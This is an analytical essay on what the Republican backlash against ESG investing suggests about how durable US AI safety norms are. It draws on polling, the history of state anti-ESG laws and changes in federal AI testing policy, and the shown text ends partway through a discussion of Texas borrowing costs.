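# What the political backlash against ESG suggests about how durable AI safety norms are

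## ESG, AI safety commitments and what it means for them to last

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three kinds of factor that investors, lenders and companies weigh in their decisions and reports. A pension fund practises ESG when it asks what a carbon price would do to a power company's earnings, or when it votes against a chief executive's pay. For most of two decades, almost nobody outside finance paid attention to it. Republican politicians in the United States began attacking it in about 2021. States penalised it, regulators dropped rules, and many of the firms that had developed the practice abandoned it.

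An AI safety norm is an expectation, voluntary or legal, about how developers of advanced AI test, secure, report on or limit their models. Most American AI safety norms date from 2023 or later, and they began much as ESG did: companies made promises, officials encouraged them, and Congress stayed out of it. They have already been through one change of party in the White House. ESG helps show what happens to such commitments when a political party decides to fight them. But it is only one case, and an imperfect match, because ESG investors pressed other people's companies to change, whereas AI developers mostly make promises about their own products. National security officials also have their own reasons for wanting powerful models tested.

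### Where ESG came from

In January 2004, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to the chief executives of 55 large financial institutions, asking them to work out how environmental, social and governance questions belonged in ordinary financial analysis. A working group drafted a report between March and May with Swiss government funding, and the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate-responsibility initiative, published it in June as *Who Cares Wins* (2004). The cover listed twenty names, including Goldman Sachs, HSBC and Morgan Stanley, although the summary gives the number as eighteen. The UN's *Investment houses endorse assessing businesses on social, environmental performance* (2004) put the assets under their control at $6 trillion.

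These institutions based their case on financial returns. They wrote that climate change, toxic waste, workplace safety, bribery and executive pay could all affect a company's value over a long enough period. So they extended "materiality", the test of whether a fact matters to an investor, to cover ten years and beyond. Their argument depended heavily on that horizon. In a 2003 survey they cited, 78% of European fund managers and analysts thought that managing social and environmental risk raised a company's market value in the long term, but only 32% thought it did so over three to twelve months.

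They also avoided the terms "sustainability" and "corporate citizenship", which meant different things to different people, and named the three topics instead. Hilson (2024), in *Climate change and the politicization of ESG in the US*, treats this choice as deliberate. American conservatives had been attacking "corporate social responsibility" since the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay against it, and the new term was meant to be uncontroversial.

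Fiduciary duty also gave them a legal reason. Pension trustees must manage money in the interest of the fund's members. With limited exceptions, they may not sell oil shares just because they worry about the climate, but they may sell if they think the market underprices oil's legal and regulatory risks. ESG kept investors within those limits. This distinguished it from impact investing, which aims to produce a measurable social benefit alongside a return.

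ESG's neutral name and financial rationale kept it out of political controversy for about seventeen years, but Republican critics later concluded that the rationale was a disguise for a campaign against fossil fuels.

### Disclosure, votes and joint pledges

Critics eventually attacked three activities, of which disclosure is the oldest. In 2004 the endorsing institutions asked companies to report on ESG matters in a more standardised format, and asked regulators to require a minimum of such reporting. They wanted voluntary, market-driven bodies to write the detailed standards. Climate reporting centres on emissions, which accountants divide into a company's direct emissions (Scope 1), those from the energy it buys (Scope 2), and those of its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). Scope 3 causes most of the difficulty because a company has to get the numbers from firms it does not control.

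Shareholders also vote on directors and on proposals from other shareholders, and fund managers usually cast those votes on behalf of the people whose money they hold. *Who Cares Wins* had already asked investors to develop voting strategies on ESG issues. The request mattered far more once index funds, which buy a slice of the whole market, had grown to about a fifth of the American stock market. *Shareholder-Driven CSR Tries to Outmaneuver the Polity* (Roe, 2025) explains why academics and activists placed hope in the managers of such funds, including BlackRock and Vanguard. An investor who owns only a factory profits when it pollutes, but one who owns the whole market also owns the businesses that the pollution damages, and so has some reason to object.

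Roe, a Harvard law professor, thinks the activists were wrong to say they needed shareholders because government was broken. If Congress had refused a carbon tax because oil interests and suburban drivers opposed it, those groups would also resist a private substitute as soon as it began to work. Roe grants that such opposition can be overcome, since the civil rights movement overcame something similar. The argument applies only partly to AI. Companies did make safety promises when there was no federal law, but it is harder than it was for carbon to tell how much the lack of a law was due to organised opposition and how much to the newness of the subject.

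Joint climate pledges came later than the other two. Groups of banks, insurers or fund managers pledged to cut the emissions tied to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The best known group, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, started in 2021 with UN backing. Pledging together was easier because no bank had to fear being the only one to turn business away. But it also meant that competitors were making an agreement, which tends to attract antitrust scrutiny.

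### The forms an AI safety norm takes

The weakest forms of AI safety norms are companies' own policies and promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early one in September 2023. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces directly. Leading developers made a set of these to the Biden White House in 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the G7 governments based their code of conduct heavily on them. Voluntary commitments can also expire. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit the technology's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus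 found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference.

Executive orders, which are a president's instructions to federal agencies, bind companies only where a statute already gives the government some power over them. Agencies also issue guidance, which companies may follow or ignore. The main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Congress does not have to vote on such a change.

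The states have written the binding law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points to a series of such laws in New York and California. State AI laws also face opposition in Washington. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress could also override state laws, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do this for three years.

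Congress had passed no general statute on frontier models by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard could follow. President Trump keeps the veto, so neither party could easily pass or repeal such a law alone.

The table shows who can undo each form. It includes binding agency regulations, which have so far mattered more for ESG than for AI. The times are typical ones, not legal limits.

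| Form | Who can undo it | Procedure | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company's management or board | Publish a weaker version, or stop following the old one | Days |
| Voluntary commitment | Each company that signed | Withdraw, ignore it or let it expire | Immediate |
| Executive order | The president in office | Sign a new order | One day |
| Agency guidance or testing programme | The agency's head, often at the White House's request | Rewrite or withdraw the document; reassign staff | Days to months |
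| Binding agency regulation | The agency, a court or Congress | New rulemaking with public comment; a lawsuit; a repeal | A year or more, though a court can suspend a rule in weeks |
| State statute | The state's legislature and governor, a court or Congress | Repeal or amendment; a ruling against the law; preemption | One or more legislative sessions, though a court can block a law in weeks |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president, or a court | Repeal through both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds override; a ruling against the law | Usually years |

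The table covers only formal reversals, but officials and companies can also weaken rules and commitments informally. An agency that dislikes a statute can decline to enforce it or leave the relevant office unstaffed. A company can keep a framework on its website and assign nobody to it. Conversely, a bank may keep measuring climate risk long after it has left every climate alliance and removed the term from its annual report. Legal strength alone is therefore a poor measure of durability.

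### Name, legal form and practice

A norm can last in name, in legal form or in practice. It lasts in name if people still use the same term for it. It lasts in legal form if the order, rule, contract or statute that contains it is still in force. It lasts in practice if organisations still do what it requires, about as thoroughly as before. A norm can last in one of these ways and not in the others. Practice matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest to observe, because the evidence often depends on what companies and agencies choose to publish.

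The US government's AI testing centre still exists, but it has had three names in three years. The Biden administration launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and gave it the added job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. In September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

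The office's legal basis also changed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, but the office stayed open inside the Commerce Department. Federal testing before release is now based on a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

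In practice, the centre still has the task of assessing new models. But it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same report, adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither the centre's change of name in 2025 nor its continued existence is a reliable sign of whether the norm has lasted. It is more likely that the testing has survived in some form, but that outsiders have lost most of their means of judging how good it is.

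Until someone attacks a commitment, we don't know whether it can last. The informative cases are therefore those in which people with the power to end a norm wanted to end it, or at least had no wish to keep it.

### The two histories in outline

The ESG backlash:

- **2021:** The hedge fund Engine No. 1 wins seats on Exxon's board in a campaign about climate strategy. Texas passes an early boycott law, which denies public business to financial firms that state officials judge to be shunning oil and gas.
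- **2022–2023:** Other Republican-led states pass boycott laws, or laws that require managers of public funds to consider financial return only.
- **2024:** The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, adopts a climate disclosure rule in March and pauses it in April. In November Texas and ten other states bring an antitrust suit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.
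- **2025:** By January the largest US banks have left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The commission stops defending its rule in March. The alliance closes in October.
- **2026:** Litigation over the state laws and the antitrust claims continues.

US policy on AI safety:

- **2023:** Developers make voluntary commitments at the White House in July. Biden signs his AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October.
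- **2024:** Colorado passes its AI law.
- **2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order in January. California and New York enact frontier-model laws. In December Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* sets beside the order of the following June.
- **2026:** Trump brings back pre-release testing in June, in voluntary form. Officials finish the testing framework in August but keep it from the public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the Democrats win both chambers of Congress.

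## How a technical standard becomes a party issue

ESG passed through roughly five stages on its way into American party politics, and AI safety has been through some of them too:

1. Specialists develop a practice that few other people follow.
2. Leaders of one party, or members of an elite that the other party's voters dislike, adopt it in public.
3. Opponents give it a hostile label that ties it to something their voters already resent.
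4. Party leaders repeat the label until their voters know which side is theirs.
5. Politicians who break with their party on the subject start to pay for it with donors, activists or primary voters.

The stages can overlap. A practice can become a party issue among politicians while most voters are still unaware of it, as happened with ESG.

### How Republicans recast ESG

By 2021 Larry Fink, the chief executive of BlackRock, was the public face of ESG. Two developments then gave Republicans an opening, according to Hilson in *Climate change and the politicization of ESG in the US*. The #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements had led companies to expand their diversity programmes, which drew attention to the social part of ESG. And Engine No. 1 replaced three of Exxon's directors with the help of votes from BlackRock and Vanguard, Exxon's two largest shareholders. People behind the campaign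 later said they had acted on risk and return, but to Republican politicians it looked as if fund managers had pushed a large American oil company leftwards.

The oil and gas industry also had money at stake. It makes up nearly 8% of American GDP by its trade group's estimate, and its political donations go mainly to Republicans. If investors price climate risk into oil shares, oil companies pay more for capital, whatever the investors' motives. Hilson therefore suspects that the dispute over whether ESG had a hidden political aim is a distraction, since ESG threatened the industry even as a purely financial practice.

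Opponents called ESG "woke". Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president, wrote in 2022 that ESG let the left accomplish "what it could never hope to achieve at the ballot box". Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, described it as an attempt to impose "ruling class ideology" through companies and fund managers. Both men had changed the subject from what a carbon price would do to a power company's earnings to who gave fund managers the right to make energy policy, which voters can have a view on without knowing any finance.

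The label had a serious complaint behind it. Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2024, objected that fund managers had made firm-wide pledges and then voted all their clients' shares accordingly, including those of clients who had never agreed to it. He did not object to people investing their own money for environmental ends. Fink said BlackRock looked at sustainability "because we are capitalists and fiduciaries to our clients", which answers the charge about motive but does not address the clients' lack of consent.

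ESG's supporters also tried re-explaining its original purpose, which Hilson calls "confronting", and proposed splitting climate from the more divisive social topics, which Hilson calls "separating". Hilson doubts either could work soon. Better explanations don't remove an industry's financial interest, and climate was already a party issue by itself.

Two years into the attacks, most Americans were still unfamiliar with ESG. In April 2023, Gallup's *ESG Not Making Waves With American Public* put the share who were very or somewhat familiar with it at 37%, against 36% in 2021. Republicans and Democrats were equally unfamiliar with it. When Gallup asked whether "the movement to promote the use" of ESG factors was a positive or negative development, and offered "no opinion" as an answer, 59% chose "no opinion", 22% said positive and 19% said negative. The parties split only when Gallup made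 people choose how retirement funds should invest. Among Republicans, 64% wanted managers to consider only financial factors, while 59% of Democrats wanted them to include ESG.

So Republican politicians were not responding to demand from their voters. More likely, defending ESG would have gained them nothing with people who had never heard of it and risked angering donors and activists who had. The popularity of ESG's aims didn't protect it. In an earlier Gallup poll, 64% of respondents did not know the term, yet 84% said that how a company treats its employees matters to them as customers. AI safety's supporters often cite similar polls showing approval of a principle, but ESG's history is a reason not to assume that such approval will protect safety norms.

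### What party cues do to opinion

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue to take. People rely on these cues most when they cannot easily judge an issue themselves, as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues about climate science. Cues save effort, but they can lead voters to adopt a position without much thought about whether it is accurate.

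Cues from the opposing party may influence people's views more than cues from their own. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) studied why Republicans had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly (2001–2014) and yearly (1986–2014) measures of scepticism, and used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes, including cues from party leaders. Scepticism moved with those cues, especially the ones from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans were reacting against what they heard Democratic leaders say.

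A series of polls can only show that two things moved together, so the study also included an experiment in which 3,000 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, responded to party cues. These recruits are not a representative sample of the country, but the experiment and the polls have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

Party leaders can't shape every belief. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Leaders seem most able to shape opinion where people hold no firm convictions, and most people probably had none about AI safety in 2023.

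If the same process applies to AI, a Democratic president's endorsement of a safety norm puts that norm at risk even before any Republican attacks it.

### Partisan triggers in early AI policy

From 2019 to 2022, AI policy had hardly any party cues. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures during that period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 state legislators, received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, and traced how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They propose four "partisan triggers": how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who joins the debate, and which established policy area the bill ends up in.

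Idaho's 2019 law on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial shows the effect of redefining the problem. Its supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and met resistance. The Republican sponsor then focused on the "black box" problem, that nobody outside the vendor could see how the algorithms weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement that the algorithms be free of bias, kept the requirement for public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously.

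In Illinois, support for regulating AI in hiring depended on what the rules required. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report the race of applicants and hires, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

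Colorado legislators split along party lines over a 2021 bill on insurance algorithms, but much less so over a 2022 bill on facial recognition. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the first bill or asked for drastic changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the second bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The second bill covered schools as well as police, which moved the debate partly away from the familiar argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for this kind of move, which steers a new issue towards whichever policy field offers the easiest politics.

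The survey found that legislators agreed on principles but disagreed about means. Among Democrats, 76% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred something softer. Jacobson and colleagues warn that bipartisan votes for mild measures may therefore be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice requirement to head off stricter rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards them.

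These findings come from a survey with a response rate of about 2% and from four laws that passed, so they exclude bills that partisanship killed. None of the laws concerned frontier models. The triggers are best treated as a hypothesis to test against later events.

### Labels, enemies and campaign money since 2023

AI safety norms fit the ESG pattern reasonably well. Biden's 2023 executive order covered both safety tests for the most powerful models and civil rights and equity, which made it easy for Republicans to attack the whole order as progressive social policy. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal the order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That July, Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

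The July order dealt with political bias in the models that agencies buy and did not change tests for dangerous capabilities. Critics have thus applied the label "woke" mainly to work on fairness, as they did to the social part of ESG. Separating fairness from dangerous capabilities may work better for AI than a similar separation did for ESG, because a test of whether a model can break into a power grid has no obvious connection to arguments about race and gender.

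David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, was among those who labeled people who warn of catastrophe "doomers". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company spread alarm to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a God complex. This is the closest parallel in AI politics to the campaign against BlackRock and Fink, in which one firm and its chief executive came to stand for the whole norm. Yet four months later the same administration adopted a version of the norm by bringing back pre-release testing, despite its hostility to the norm's best-known corporate advocate.

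Campaign money has not followed party lines either. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and is run by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. Each side set up separate committees to back Democrats and Republicans. Donors to a party cause normally try to help one party beat the other, but these donors were trying to win over factions in both. The money does bear out a prediction by Jacobson and colleagues that AI developers, whose early lobbying was scattered, would become more organised. They thought this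 would make bipartisan action harder.

The June 2026 testing order combines two features that kept earlier bills out of party fights. It is voluntary for developers, and it falls under national security, where Republicans tend to trust the government more. But national security has its own party division over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead. In a Fox News poll in May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on rules, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. A treaty would provoke this dispute, which voluntary tests by an American agency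 avoid.

### Opinion on AI regulation by party

Voters know much more about AI than they did about ESG. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that 76% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), a larger survey of 2,980 people in October 2026, found the same with bigger majorities.

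Other polls come from groups with a stake in the results. *National AI Toplines* (2025) is from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The AI Policy Institute, whose figures appear in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, campaigns for regulation. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, has no named sponsor. The results of these polls are still close to those of the university surveys.

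| What respondents chose or supported | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that the government "will not regulate artificial intelligence enough", rather than too much | Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Worry that it "will not regulate business enough", rather than too much | Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| Developers must meet minimum national safety standards before release | Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | 87% | 82% | 5 |
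| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The same question | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| A "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | Star-Telegram, 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Safety ahead of innovation as the priority for AI | *Trump and AI*, Sept 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
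| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, Sept 2026 | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government is doing "too little" to regulate AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, Oct 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |

Demand Progress asked the same people two similar questions, and the parties were 40 points apart on regulating business but 9 points apart on regulating AI. Most Republicans did not yet see AI regulation as another case of government interference.

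The gap is wider when a question asks people to judge what the government has done, which partly means judging whoever runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024 that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% and 74%. The parties might well switch places again under a Democratic president, so some of the Democratic enthusiasm for more regulation may be distrust of Trump.

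Partisan gaps are also much larger when a poll question names the parties. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be free to make their own AI laws, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. It then described a fight in which Republicans wanted to block state laws through the annual military funding bill and Democrats resisted. This time, 71% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans said Democrats should refuse to support the bill. This was not an experiment, and the later question was also about military funding, so the party names can't explain all of the gap's growth from 10 points to 53. But a wider gap is roughly what party-cue theory would predict.

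Early signs of the last stage have also appeared among Democrats. When a Demand Progress survey told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main sponsors of a bill to block state AI laws, 49% said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a Democratic member of Congress who supported it, and 30% said they would be less likely. People rarely follow through on such threats, and the question's wording encouraged this one. Even so, a Democrat such as Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft bill with a three-year preemption, has reason to take it seriously.

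Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI so far. A Fox News poll in April 2026 found that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on the issue by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), and a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one. The parties are likely to compete more over AI. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living at 61%.

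### A populist right that distrusts AI companies

Party interest and populist resentment both gave Republicans reason to attack ESG, because the oil industry was an ally and donor and the fund managers were an unpopular elite. The two motives conflict on AI. Technology investors have become important to Trump's coalition, but much of the populist right regards Silicon Valley as a liberal monopoly that censors conservatives and endangers children.

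Some politicians who opposed ESG have therefore supported AI regulation. DeSantis, who had attacked ESG as ruling-class ideology, called a federal ban on state AI laws a subsidy to Big Tech. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 to propose mandatory federal testing of advanced models before release, which goes well beyond Trump's voluntary scheme. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By contrast, no prominent faction of Republican politicians defended ESG.

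This wing can draw support from Republican voters. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that most Republicans do not trust big technology companies to serve society's interest in developing data centres. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% between early spring and summer 2026. That anger may have more to do with land and electricity bills than with dangerous models, but it makes the industry harder for Republicans to champion than oil was.

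Distrust of AI companies is starting to divide by party. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Broader concern about AI also diverged. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, while the Republican share had dropped 9 points since 2023. Republicans may be taking their cue from the president, who appears on stage with AI executives.

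Populists can describe AI safety rules as a restraint on Big Tech, or as a way for a liberal AI company and its wealthy allies to control everyone else. The second description is close to what Pence and DeSantis said about ESG, and Sacks was promoting it when he attacked Anthropic. That description becomes more plausible as AI safety depends more on a single company and its money.

### Whether a party issue is always worse

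Many people who work on AI safety want to keep it out of party politics, and the backlash against ESG is good evidence for their view. Once one party made opposing ESG part of its programme, each election it won put at risk any ESG policy that depended on officials' discretion, as most AI safety norms do.

The usual argument for making a standard a party issue is that parties pass laws, whereas quiet consensus tends to produce promises. No federal ESG statute passed during the seventeen years when ESG was uncontroversial. While AI policy was still bipartisan, it produced taskforces, voluntary commitments and a few mild state laws. The two frontier-model laws of 2025 came from California and New York, where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office. A party closely identified with an issue will spend scarce legislative time on it and has a reason to defend the resulting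 law.

The four state laws in Jacobson and colleagues are mixed evidence on whether strong rules have to divide the parties. Idaho's legislators reached unanimity by dropping the requirement that algorithms be free of bias. Colorado's insurance law, the first of its kind in the country, passed with only Democratic votes. But Colorado's pause on new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, probably the toughest of the four laws, had Republican votes too, so strong rules can sometimes pass without a party fight.

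A norm's legal form matters most. One party's support does little to protect a voluntary commitment or an executive order, but it can protect a statute, which is much harder to undo. The subject of the disagreement also matters. ESG's opponents wanted the practice to stop. Most Republican voters say they want more regulation of AI, so the parties could fight over who regulates it and how, which would do much less harm than a fight over whether to test models at all.

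## Anti-ESG state laws and the use of public contracts to punish company policies

State governments hire banks to sell their bonds and fund managers to invest their pensions, and losing such a large customer hurts these companies more than hostile speeches do. From 2021, Republican-led states used their position as customers to punish companies for ESG policies without having to make the policies illegal. The Trump administration has since used federal contracts against AI developers in much the same way.

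### Four kinds of anti-ESG law

| Type | Who must comply | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott law | Banks, fund managers and other firms that want public business | Do not shun the protected industry, and certify as much | Texas SB 13 (oil and gas) and SB 19 (firearms), 2021 |
| Pecuniary-factor law | Managers of public funds | Consider only financial return when investing and voting | Florida HB 3, 2023 |
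| Consent rule | Brokers and investment advisers | Get a client's signature before pursuing non-financial aims with the client's money | Missouri securities rules, 2023 |
| Proxy-adviser rule | Firms that advise shareholders how to vote | Disclose when advice does not rest solely on shareholders' financial interests | Texas SB 2337, 2025 |

Pecuniary-factor laws are usually milder than boycott laws. They govern how a state's own managers invest its money. ESG's founders had always justified ESG by long-term returns, so a manager can still consider climate risk as long as the recorded reasons are financial. Boycott laws are broader because they penalise a bank for how it treats customers other than the state.

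Texas was the first state to pass boycott laws of this kind. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) reports that 17 states had proposed or passed laws against ESG policies in finance by 2022. Pleiades Strategy, a consultancy that tracks and opposes such bills, counted about 165 bills and resolutions in 37 states in 2023, of which roughly 20 became law. In 2024 it counted about 160 in 28 states, and fewer than ten passed.

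Cost was one reason so many anti-ESG bills failed. Indiana's fiscal analysts warned in 2023 that a pecuniary-factor bill could cost the state's pension funds $6.7 billion in returns over ten years, and legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Bankers and pension officials raised similar objections in other Republican states, where they had more influence than environmental groups did.

### How Texas's SB 13 worked

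SB 13 protected the oil and gas industry. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas struck down SB 13 in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes how the law worked.

The law said a financial company was boycotting if it refused to deal with a fossil-fuel company, stopped doing business with it, or took "any action" intended to penalise it, harm it economically or limit commercial relations with it. The reason had to be that the company was in the fossil-fuel business and had not pledged to exceed the environmental standards required by law. Doing the same to a firm that did business with such a company also counted. The law exempted anything done for an "ordinary business purpose", which it did not define.

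The state comptroller, Texas's chief financial officer, then drew up a list of boycotters. The comptroller could use public information, including research by nonprofit groups, and could ask a company to confirm in writing that it was not boycotting. The law presumed that a company was boycotting if it did not reply within 60 days, and the comptroller did not have to believe the replies that came.

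Six state funds, including the teachers' pension fund, had to act on the list. They warned each listed company and, if it had not changed its conduct after 90 days, generally had to sell its publicly traded securities. They could keep the securities if selling would probably lose money or make the fund deviate from its benchmark. The largest single withdrawal came in March 2024, when the Texas Permanent School Fund pulled about $8.5 billion from BlackRock.

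A separate provision required any company with ten or more full-time employees that wanted a public contract worth over $100,000 to certify that it would not boycott energy companies during the contract. According to the Dallas Observer, this mattered so much for bonds because the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, has to approve local governments' bond deals and enforced the rules by investigating banks.

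By 2025 the comptroller's list had more than 300 names. The comptroller had said publicly that a company could get off it by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing. BlackRock came off the list that June after leaving two climate initiatives, and Glenn Hegar, the comptroller at the time, called this a "meaningful victory" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Officials can check a company's memberships much more easily than how its fund managers weigh climate risk. The law therefore put most of its pressure on public affiliations, and a company could satisfy the comptroller while changing little about how it invested.

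### What the boycott laws cost Texas borrowers

A school district that borrows by selling bonds needs an underwriter, a bank that buys the bonds and resells them to investors. When SB 13 and SB 19 took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market: Citigroup, JP Morgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets. The five had underwritten about 35% of the state's municipal debt.

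Garrett, of the Wharton business school, and Ivanov, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied how the laws affected interest costs. Public borrowers tend to go back to the same bank, so Garrett and Ivanov compared borrowers that had relied heavily on the five banks with borrowers that hadn't. A simple before-and-after comparison would have picked up everything else that was moving interest rates at the time. The school district in Pflugerville, near Austin, had placed about 70% of its past bond volume with the five banks, while Mesquite's district, near Dallas, had never used them. If the laws raised borrowing costs, Pflugerville's should have risen more than Mesquite's.

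Garrett and Ivanov measured how much each borrower relied on the five banks from 2007 to 2016, well before anyone proposed the laws. They then compared bond yields, the interest rates investors receive, before September 2021 and in the eight months after. They also ran a version that included borrowers in other states, to remove the effect of any nationwide changes for borrowers that use large banks.

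Yields rose 0.38 percentage points more for Texas borrowers that had relied on the five banks for over half their business than for less reliant ones. The average Texas yield was then about 2%, so their borrowing costs went up by nearly a fifth. They also became more likely to negotiate with a bank instead of holding an auction, and their auctions drew fewer bidders. The two groups' yields had moved together for years beforehand. When Garrett and Ivanov reran the auction tests with a pretend start date of September 2019, the effects disappeared, so a seasonal pattern is an unlikely explanation.

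They then averaged over all Texas borrowing, weighted by size, and got an increase of 0.144 percentage points. That is $1.44 a year for each $1,000 borrowed. They multiplied it by the $31.8 billion that Texas borrowers raised in those eight months, and by the average duration of the debt, which is roughly how long investors wait for their money:

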